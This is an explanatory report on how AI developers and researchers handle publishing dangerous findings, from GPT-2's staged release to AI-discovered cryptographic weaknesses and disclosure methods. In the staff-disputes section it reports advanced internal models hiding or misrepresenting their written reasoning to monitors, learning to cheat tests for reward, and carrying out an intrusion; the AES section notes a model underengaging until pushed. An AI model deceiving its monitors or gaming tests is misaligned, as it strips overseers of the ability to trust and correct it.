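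Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that the restriction on GPT-2 hindered the wrong people. She said most academics could not afford to rebuild the model, but a government running online propaganda could do so fairly easily. The student replications support her view that a determined group could rebuild it, but academics evidently could too if Google lent them the machines.

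Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that GPT-2 was dangerous. He doubted that better text would help anyone do harm, saying that people who spread false stories mostly copy and paste from other stories, and that spam filters look at a sender's address and recent activity as well as the prose. I find this the hardest objection to answer, and the partner studies did not test it. Researchers at Cornell measured whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, whereas Rao's claim was that propagandists already had plenty of believable articles.

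Miles Brundage, who worked on AI's social impact at OpenAI, replied that the laboratory had consulted outside experts and was acutely aware of the drawbacks for other researchers of withholding the model. OpenAI was considering letting more people test it. He said the warning concerned a broad class of increasingly capable text generators as well as GPT-2, and conceded that OpenAI should have drawn that distinction more precisely. He also pointed out that a full release would be irreversible. This argument is sound, but it applies to any model, so it can justify little more than a pause for study.

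The critics had good reason to object to the publicity. Newspapers ran headlines about a machine so powerful that its makers had to lock it up for the good of humanity. Rao blamed OpenAI for priming reporters with that story and said that briefing them in advance under embargo had made the coverage worse. Brundage said OpenAI had told journalists that the model often broke down and had hoped they would notice this themselves, but they did so less than it had expected.

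### Attempts at a common rule

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, hosted a dinner with OpenAI to find out whether review before publication could work. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, data and trained model for an invented breakthrough, for instance in generating video or finding software flaws automatically.

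The players repeatedly pointed out that if one company stayed silent, another might publish something similar within months or a few years. They therefore thought it more realistic to plan a delay, and decide how defenders would use it, than to try to suppress a result for good. Many also said that it was easier to avoid harm when designing a project than after finishing it, because a company that has already spent the money will find it painful to publish nothing.

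Afterwards the hosts surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported no consensus in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* One group wanted openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. The groups agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, it should have common rules across organisations.

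Twenty people at and around one dinner are weak evidence. But *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* drew on a survey that autumn of 524 researchers with papers at two leading conferences. According to *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, they also disagreed about how much to disclose when presenting a new model.

Two years later the organisation published six recommendations. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) addresses two to each of three groups:

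1. Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers.
2. They should make it normal to discuss what the research might lead to.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
4. They should praise researchers who point out harmful ones.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers consider consequences.
6. They should set up a separate review process for papers according to risk.

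The first recommendation is that authors report what is new about their work, why they did it, what might follow from it, and how much computing power it took. The more a paper contributes, the more thought its authors should give to its effects. For example, someone who publishes a method for altering video should mention its legitimate uses, such as face-swapping in films, and where possible point to ways of detecting altered video.

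This is reasonable advice, though it asks authors to disclose more in a debate that began with a withheld model. Most of the six proposals would help people notice a danger, but they offer much less help to a researcher deciding whether a known danger is serious enough to withhold a paper. The white paper acknowledges that its proposals could backfire, for example by giving people a false sense of security or by making them resent badly run reviews.

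Partnership on AI had also gathered practical objections to review inside companies. It warned that researchers may dodge a slow process, that small organisations may be unable to afford one, and that reviewers face pressure both to publish for prestige and to keep results secret to protect a lead. It also noted that coordinated disclosure is hard to borrow from computer security, where a bug can be reported to the software's owner, because nobody is in a position to fix people's tendency to believe realistic videos. A developer could tell researchers who work on detecting fakes, but it would have to decide who qualifies, and those it turns away will accuse it of gatekeeping.

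### Ethics reviews at conferences

Conferences took up the fifth recommendation most visibly, partly before the Partnership on AI made it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad, and let reviewers flag papers that raised ethical problems. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. Another conference, ICLR, had authors acknowledge a code of ethics instead, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* asked for an ethical statement in papers about identifying people.

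*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers in one survey had spent less than two hours on the NeurIPS impact statement. Authors generally preferred to write about benefits, and some described their impact on the research field when the conference had asked about society. Most conferences and journals had no ethics review, including the leading computer-vision conferences, although work on recognising faces and tracking people is much easier to misuse than most of the theory that NeurIPS publishes.

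Conference reviewers may spot a danger too late to contain it. Authors write impact statements after finishing the work, and by then they may well have posted it as a preprint, which stays public even if the conference rejects the paper. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier. It requires AI researchers who apply for certain funding to identify risks to society and explain how they will design the project to reduce them. Srikumar and colleagues wanted more experiments like these, and better evidence on whether any of them change what researchers do.

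None of the conference schemes became a general system for deciding what to withhold. OpenAI's two methods from May 2019, staged release and early sharing with chosen partners, have lasted better. Companies can adopt them without anyone else's agreement, and they are easier to apply to products, which companies control, than to papers.

### Silence about models becomes routine

OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's size and roughly where its data came from, so the Brown students who replicated GPT-2 knew how many parameters to aim for and which links to collect. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report withheld such details, citing both competition and safety, which left anyone attempting a similar replication with almost nothing to start from.

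When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it explained each stage, listed its considerations and invited objections. With GPT-4, OpenAI made no commitment to revisit what it had left out. Withholding details had become normal by then, and companies rarely explain their normal practices.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, openly made withholding research its default. It publishes research only after an explicit decision to do so, The Verge reported. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish, whereas at most universities it falls on those who want to hold a paper back. Borderline work will stay private simply because nobody gets round to arguing for its release.

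Google DeepMind's reported 2025 embargo falls somewhere between the two, since staff could still publish eventually. The *Financial Times* account describes the kind of paper affected but gives no test of harm that an outsider could apply to a particular manuscript.

### Written policies cover models, not papers

The three leading Western developers have all published safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each bases the safeguards a company must have on what its models can do. The 2025 editions covered matters such as when to deploy a model and how to protect its weights from theft, but none gave criteria for deciding whether to publish a research paper.

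OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important. OpenAI quoted this passage when it withheld GPT-2. It was a fair prediction, but the passage doesn't specify which concerns count, how serious they must be or who decides.

A threshold for releasing a model doesn't settle which research to publish, and this gap matters more now that models produce research. If a model finds an attack on a cipher, staff can't use that threshold to decide whether to publish it, because the paper could be dangerous or harmless regardless of how risky the model is or whether the company releases it.

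### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had stronger evidence for its April 2026 decision not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public than OpenAI had for its caution over GPT-2. OpenAI had text samples and a list of ways people might use them, while Anthropic's model had already found flaws in real software, such as the OpenBSD bug. Software maintainers can confirm that a bug exists, so the case for caution did not rest entirely on Anthropic's own forecast.

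Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a bug-finding model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Partners had received the larger versions of GPT-2 mainly to study them, but these organisations could also use the model to repair their own software. The delay in wider release therefore had a practical purpose and could, in principle, end once the repairs were made.

Letting the developer choose which defenders get access first creates the gatekeeping problem that the Partnership on AI foresaw. A small hospital or volunteer project outside the programme has to rely on participants to look after the software they share. Critics may also suspect that the restriction is marketing, as they did in 2019, though this suspicion is weaker when the company can show them the bugs.

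### Staff disputes over unreleased models

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

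IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the sources were anonymous. Two dozen people can't show how widely their colleagues share the view, but that is still a lot of people to tell a reporter much the same thing about their own industry. Some of them thought the problems could be fixed.

The employees who spoke to Axios were afraid of losing control of the models, whereas in 2019 OpenAI worried about what people would do with GPT-2, not what it would do by itself. One reason for the employees' fear is reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for passing a test and can learn to cheat if cheating scores better. Another is that researchers had checked models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version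 of it for the people monitoring them.

Withholding a model from the public does little to reduce this kind of danger. It keeps criminals from using the model, but the developer's staff still run it, often on harder tasks and with fewer restrictions than customers have. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Anthropic made the same point in its reply to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed a recent model's early training to allow for more security.

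That delay is a form of restraint that no publication policy would cover, because Anthropic decided on it before there was a model to withhold. It is also close to the dinner guests' 2019 advice that precautions work best before a project is finished.

One proposal would have companies keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics that do not expose the models' full abilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that testing and using such models internally is still risky. The proposal would also leave a few companies with capabilities that nobody else could examine and a strong commercial incentive to keep using them.

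Some of the employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company explained in its reply what happens when employees who have tested a model think it is too dangerous and executives disagree. IBTimes UK reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for the public to hear directly from the employees. Until that happens, outsiders must rely mostly on anonymous accounts and the companies' statements, because they cannot test the models in dispute.

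## What happened when AI models began finding weaknesses in encryption?

Outsiders could not test the unreleased models, but in 2026 they could check some of the results AI models produced in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption, digital signatures and similar protections. A break is dual-use because a scheme's users learn that they should replace it, while attackers learn how to defeat it. Attackers may well be ready first, because replacing encryption takes years. According to MeriTalk, US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Manufacturers also build some cryptography into hardware that is difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to buy new equipment.

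An early warning still helps, because spies can store encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have the means. CBS News reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing data for this purpose. Better encryption installed later will not protect data they have already taken.

### HAWK, a scheme that nobody used yet

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to be post-quantum, meaning able to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of today's signature schemes. HAWK was still a candidate in a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advanced it and eight others to the third round in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

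HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Two copies of the model worked on the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to make it work.

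HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover a secret key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would give attackers a shortcut, but had not settled whether they could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target for attacks, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have required doubling the key size, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

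Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June and gave advance copies of the research to the US government and industry partners. It published the research with demonstration code on 28 July and alerted NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. This coordinated disclosure was easier than most because Anthropic knew whom to tell, and the designers could remove the danger by withdrawing a scheme that no product used.

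Separate attacks on HAWK by other people date from 25 June and 17 July, before Anthropic published. The dates suggest that Anthropic could not have counted on a long period of secrecy, though they don't show that anyone else had found the same symmetry. The earlier proof may help explain the timing, since anyone who had read it knew where to look. HAWK is a poor guide to how quickly people usually rediscover weaknesses, because NIST publishes its candidates so that people will attack them.

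Anthropic's second reason to wait before publishing was that it needed to check the model's work. The other July result concerned AES, which encrypts data by scrambling it in repeated rounds. Mythos made the best attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can carry it out in practice or confirm it by running it. The model took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

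At the end of the July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

### Two weeks in November

On 16 November, Anthropic privately shared new results about lattices with several cryptographers, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Unreleased Claude models had found the results. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government. Other researchers heard of the results after a mid-November workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

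The rumours became public on 25 November, when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies quantum computing, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". He was much less sure what they were. One claim he had heard was that a laboratory could now factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA, a method that protects a great deal of internet traffic. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* also reported that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, had heard of three breaks, involving factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a lattice problem.

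On Friday 27 November, Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and would not endanger deployed systems, according to The Tech Portal. Speculation continued. On Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed distinguished cryptographers but no incident, and many people took the link as a hint that Anthropic had broken something important. Weis then explained that the group was independent and that his post was not a company announcement.

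Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had also seen the research. The Block reported that Kobeissi had received a draft as well. That Sunday Hoskinson posted a hash of one paper's title, according to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026). By Monday morning Michael DeBono had recovered the title with the help of the AI models Gemini and Claude Fable. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned an announcement, and three researchers who had reviewed the main paper described it anonymously to NPR. At about 6 p.m. on Monday, 30 November, Anthropic published four papers and CIRG published its assessment.

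The method stayed secret until publication. On Monday, Aaronson was still waiting to learn how the algorithm worked. But people had learned that a result existed, then roughly what it concerned, and then its title, and they guessed the rest.

### What the lattice attack does

Lattice schemes protect a secret with a problem that becomes very hard in many dimensions, such as recovering hidden numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Designers can shorten the keys by giving the lattice a repeating algebraic structure, but an attacker might find a way to exploit that structure. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards have this risk because they use structured lattices. They are ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages.

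Anthropic's main paper describes an algorithm for a quantum computer that exploits such structure. Let n be the size of each structured block in the lattice and k the number of blocks, called the rank. Ignoring some smaller factors, CIRG gives the running time as:

**time = n^(poly(k) · log n)**

Here poly(k) means some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial in n, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For example, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 raises n^(log₂ n), a simplified version of the running time, from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. These figures illustrate growth only, not the work needed for an actual attack. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

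The two standards increase security by adding more blocks, which raises k, while keeping the block size n at 256. The attack needs vastly more computation as k grows. CIRG estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far from practical. The group therefore concluded that the finding does not come close to compromising the current standards.

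Some copies of the news stories lost the superscript and printed this number as "21000". NPR also referred to quantum bits where CIRG had referred to operations. The difference matters because engineers can hope to build a machine with 21,000 quantum bits, whereas 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits.

Aaronson, one of the readers best qualified to assess the result, needed the full paper to judge its practical importance. On 30 November, before he had seen it, he wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He also gave three reasons why current encryption was not in imminent danger: the attack needs a quantum computer, its constant factors are huge, and people who already use these schemes generally combine them with others. Once the paper was out, he added that the computation required grows exponentially with the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend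 strongly on whether anyone can improve this scaling (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. Aaronson had asked years earlier why standards bodies didn't accept the larger keys, and never got a fully satisfying answer.

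CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use a mathematical result from OpenAI. Because those attacks also target structured lattices, withholding Anthropic's paper would not have kept researchers away from the subject.

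CIRG still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, a CIRG member, made the same point about companies that might stop migrating and stay on RSA, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The group also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems that let operators quickly replace any one scheme.

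### Who reviewed the attack?

CIRG has 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. They take part as individuals, so their universities and employers do not endorse the group's statements. According to its website, they "advise on how to disclose a break", how to communicate with those affected, and how to plan for resilience.

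The group can only advise, and cannot make a company submit a result, delay a paper or publish one. It is not part of a government, unlike the NSA, which once reviewed cryptography papers by voluntary agreement. Its influence depends on whether companies show it their work and whether the public trusts its members.

It was not fully independent of Anthropic, which had chosen to share the drafts with several of the people who later formed the group. They could assess only what Anthropic gave them, but they did their own work on it, using AI models to make the attack more efficient before estimating the resources it would need. Anthropic published the papers and proofs the same evening, so anyone who distrusted the group could check them. According to MeriTalk, researchers at the internet company Cloudflare examined the method the next day and also found that it would need quantum hardware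 far beyond anything that exists.

The group's timing was unfortunate. If it had already existed for a year, it could have taken on the lattice papers without anyone noticing. Instead, it launched on a Sunday with the word "incident" in its name and nothing to report, which was bound to make people wonder what incident had prompted it.

### How partial silence became news

Some mathematicians had suspected that AI companies were withholding cryptography results. They inferred this from the lack of cryptography among the many proofs the companies were publishing, including OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence was weak, because the same gap would appear if the models had tried to break the main ciphers and failed.

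Hours before Anthropic published the papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials, MeriTalk reported. They wanted to know whether advanced models might break encryption and what agencies would need to protect their networks.

On 1 December, Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" about cryptography already in use, The Block reported. He had posted that the result did not appear to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, and he asked why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Elliot Glazer blamed everyone who had kept the secret for causing unnecessary panic.

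Aaronson thought that Anthropic should have released the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. Two weeks of secrecy could not have protected anyone from the attack, because replacing a national encryption standard takes much longer. The delay did give reviewers time to estimate the resources the attack would need, so a reassuring assessment was ready on the evening the papers came out. This was useful, but they could have done the same work in public.

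On 31 July, a draft by Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, described a method that would have seriously weakened lattice cryptography. It drew wide attention among cryptographers, and about two weeks later three other researchers proved that the argument could not work, according to Keyfactor. Open publication caused some alarm there too, but it let experts read the argument and find its flaw, which they could not have done with a rumour.

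Not everyone blamed Anthropic. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) called the rumour-mongering irresponsible and pointed out that RSA is still in use 32 years after researchers learned that a quantum computer could break it. Aaronson told critics of his posts that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi wrote that people were in effect blaming Anthropic for how others had covered its work.

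Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment. The closest it came to a reply was a statement on 30 November, in which it said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, that it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat, and that it had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the government. The statement did not explain why Anthropic had said nothing while the rumours spread.

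Anthropic could have posted two sentences on 25 November, saying that it would soon publish theoretical work on lattices and that the work did not threaten systems in use. This would have revealed little more than the leaked title did, but it would not have told people whether Anthropic and OpenAI had found anything else. They had by 2 December at the latest, when the NSA issued its warning. thezvi reports that separate, unpublished findings by both companies prompted the warning. If Anthropic already knew of those findings in November, it could honestly have said that the lattice papers were harmless, but not that there was nothing to worry about.

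### The rumours that remain

Two days after the lattice papers had calmed the speculation, the NSA revived it by warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tangermann (2026) quotes this wording, but the article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, is much stronger than the NSA's statement, since a weakness can affect a system's security without breaking it. On the day of the warning, the NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

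The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, who saw two possible explanations for the warning. Either a laboratory had found a faster way to factor numbers or solve the related problem behind elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result. The second explanation looks unlikely, because thezvi describes the findings behind the warning as distinct from the published lattice papers, and the NSA continued to recommend standards that include lattice-based schemes, but this does not establish the first. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This is consistent with either a weakness in elliptic curves or ordinary caution after a government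 warning.

The hidden factoring method is still an unconfirmed rumour. No company had announced one by early December, and nobody had published evidence that RSA was broken. Of the three breaks Guillemet had heard about, only the one involving Ring-LWE matched a published result, which was far less practical than the rumours had suggested.

Rumours like these are hard for a company to deny. On 4 December, Martin Shkreli falsely claimed that someone had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. That would have implied a fast way to factor numbers on an ordinary computer. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it, which settled that rumour. But a company that denies every false rumour will eventually face a true one, and its silence will then suggest that the rumour is true.

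### Publishing the attacks that failed

On 20 November, before the rumours spread widely, Chris Peikert had proposed a way to reduce this uncertainty. Peikert is a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, a member of CIRG and chief scientific officer of the Algorand Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency. He wanted AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attacks as well as their successful ones, and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models with enough computing time to test them. Coin Insider quoted him as warning that uncertainty about what AI could break "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and might drive people away from sound ones.

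In its statement, CIRG similarly urged laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. The amount of effort matters most, because a failed attack is evidence of a system's strength only if the attacker made a serious attempt.

Suppose cryptographers think there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious weakness. If a model would find such a weakness half the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 5%. If the model would find it one time in twenty, a failed search lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Without details of the search, readers can't tell which case applies.

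The July work on AES shows that a report of failure could mislead readers if it left out how thorough the search was. In its first runs, Claude concluded that there was "nothing easy to find" and would not seriously engage with the problem. It found the improved attack after a researcher repeatedly pushed it to look for new ideas. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs and reported a failure, AES would have appeared to resist attack, even though Claude had barely searched for one.

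Publishing failures also saves attackers some wasted effort, but that seems a small drawback when the same information helps everyone else choose what to install. Anthropic has already published some of its failures, reporting that it found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones.

Access to the strongest models is harder to grant safely. Companies would have to provide computing time too, since each of the main July attacks cost about $100,000, more than many academic groups could easily spend. Wider access would also mean that more people might find a dangerous weakness and have to keep it secret. In November, a small circle of briefed experts could not keep even a title secret for two weeks. A company could begin by giving academics access only for work on schemes that are not in use, such as HAWK,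 where a successful attack harms nobody and the designers want to hear about it.

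## Can a result be disclosed in part?

After Anthropic's coordinated disclosure, HAWK's designers could withdraw it, but most weaknesses take longer to remove. In the meantime, whoever found one may want to tell the public something without helping attackers. Researchers have tried four ways to do this: announcing when the details will come out, publishing a fingerprint of the report, proving that a method works without showing it, and letting vetted people see everything.

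### Deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, sends the vendor a full technical report with a 90-day deadline. If the vendor issues a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the details. If not, the team publishes at the deadline, though it can allow up to 14 more days if the vendor commits to issuing a fix in that time. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

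The team's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. A fixed date gives vendors a reason to act sooner, because if they miss it, customers will learn about both the flaw and the failure to repair it. In the model by Arora and colleagues, a vendor left to itself also takes too long to fix a flaw.

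From February 2015, when Project Zero introduced its two-week grace period, to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, unpatched. One vendor responded 40% faster than it had seven years before. These are the team's own figures, and vendors might have become faster anyway. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

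A disclosure deadline works only if vendors believe it will be enforced. Google extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a software flaw, who received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. Before then, the public usually heard nothing until the details came out. Willis (2025) explains that the maker of a chip or driver may have a fix ready long before the companies that use it add the fix to their own products. Those companies can now see that a fix is coming and ask for it.

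The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS report sent to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January. An attacker learns very little from this, since everyone assumes that an operating system has undiscovered flaws. The team also updates the list every week, so new entries are routine. A similar notice about a widely used cipher would cause much more alarm, as the November rumours showed.

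### More flaws than anyone can fix

Project Zero had applied its disclosure deadline to about 2,100 flaws by July 2025. Anthropic reported more than twice as many over the next sixteen months, mostly to open-source projects whose maintainers may be volunteers.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
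| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Many reports were recent, so the share should rise, but no human had yet reviewed most of the candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these may be false alarms that waste the maintainers' time. Anthropic and its partners had not yet had the capacity to report other flaws that reviewers had confirmed.

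The deadline doesn't help with that backlog, because it starts running only when the maintainer receives a report. It may not help much after that either, since a volunteer with a day job may be unable to work any faster. In that case, the deadline only determines when attackers get the details.

Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers, because its reports usually cover only one part of a complete attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The argument is reasonable for the 95 flaws that the team had published unpatched over its whole history. But Anthropic has reported about 4,460 flaws that maintainers have not patched. If a tenth of those were still unpatched at their disclosure deadline, attackers would have nearly 450 to choose from.

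Attackers also need less skill than they used to. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turned public notices of patched flaws into working attacks without human help. Each attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Even the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a patch are now riskier as a result.

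It seems better for Anthropic to do more of the repair itself than to slow its reports to the pace at which maintainers fix flaws, because someone using another model might find the unreported flaws first. Project Zero often sends a suggested patch with its report, and a company whose model can find thousands of flaws should be able to do the same for many of them.

### Hashed commitments

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company was claiming thousands of serious discoveries that it couldn't describe, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. They therefore published hashes of several reports, including one on a flaw in an unnamed program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart. They promised to replace each hash with the full report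 within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

The procedure is simple:

1. The developer writes the report and computes its hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the report secret.
3. After the fix, or at the deadline, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare the two.

Changing a single character in the report produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second report with the same hash. The developer therefore can't quietly improve its report afterwards.

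A match proves that the developer had that exact file when it published the hash, but does not prove that the file contains a real finding. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Better evidence that Anthropic's findings are real comes from the outside firms, which confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of 7,349 hashes. Its "date committed" column comes from the company's own records and can show a date earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore rely only on the date when somebody outside the company first saw or saved the hash.

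A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of many speculative reports and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's ledger makes this easier to notice because withdrawn entries stay on the list, where readers can count them.

Someone can recover a short text from its hash by guessing the words and checking each guess, as happened with the title of the lattice paper. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the hash and keeping the string secret until it reveals the text.

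Hashes are useful in later disputes about who knew what and when, but they give defenders nothing they can use to patch a system. Anthropic and OpenAI could use a hash to show that they held their December findings by a certain day, without naming the affected algorithm.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret method works, which a hash can't. Someone can use it to prove that they have information that passes a stated test, without revealing the information. For example, they could prove that they know two positive whole numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether these are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

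Researchers can often show that a method works without revealing it, simply by publishing an output that others can check. For example, someone with a fast factoring method for ordinary computers could publish the factors of a very large number, and anyone could multiply them to check. Google couldn't do this in March 2026 for its new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which needed fewer computing resources than earlier ones but was designed for a quantum computer that nobody has built.

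In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical quantum bits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. A machine that had done half the calculation in advance could find the private key to a Bitcoin account about nine minutes after receiving the public key. The researchers published these estimates but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that the machine would run.

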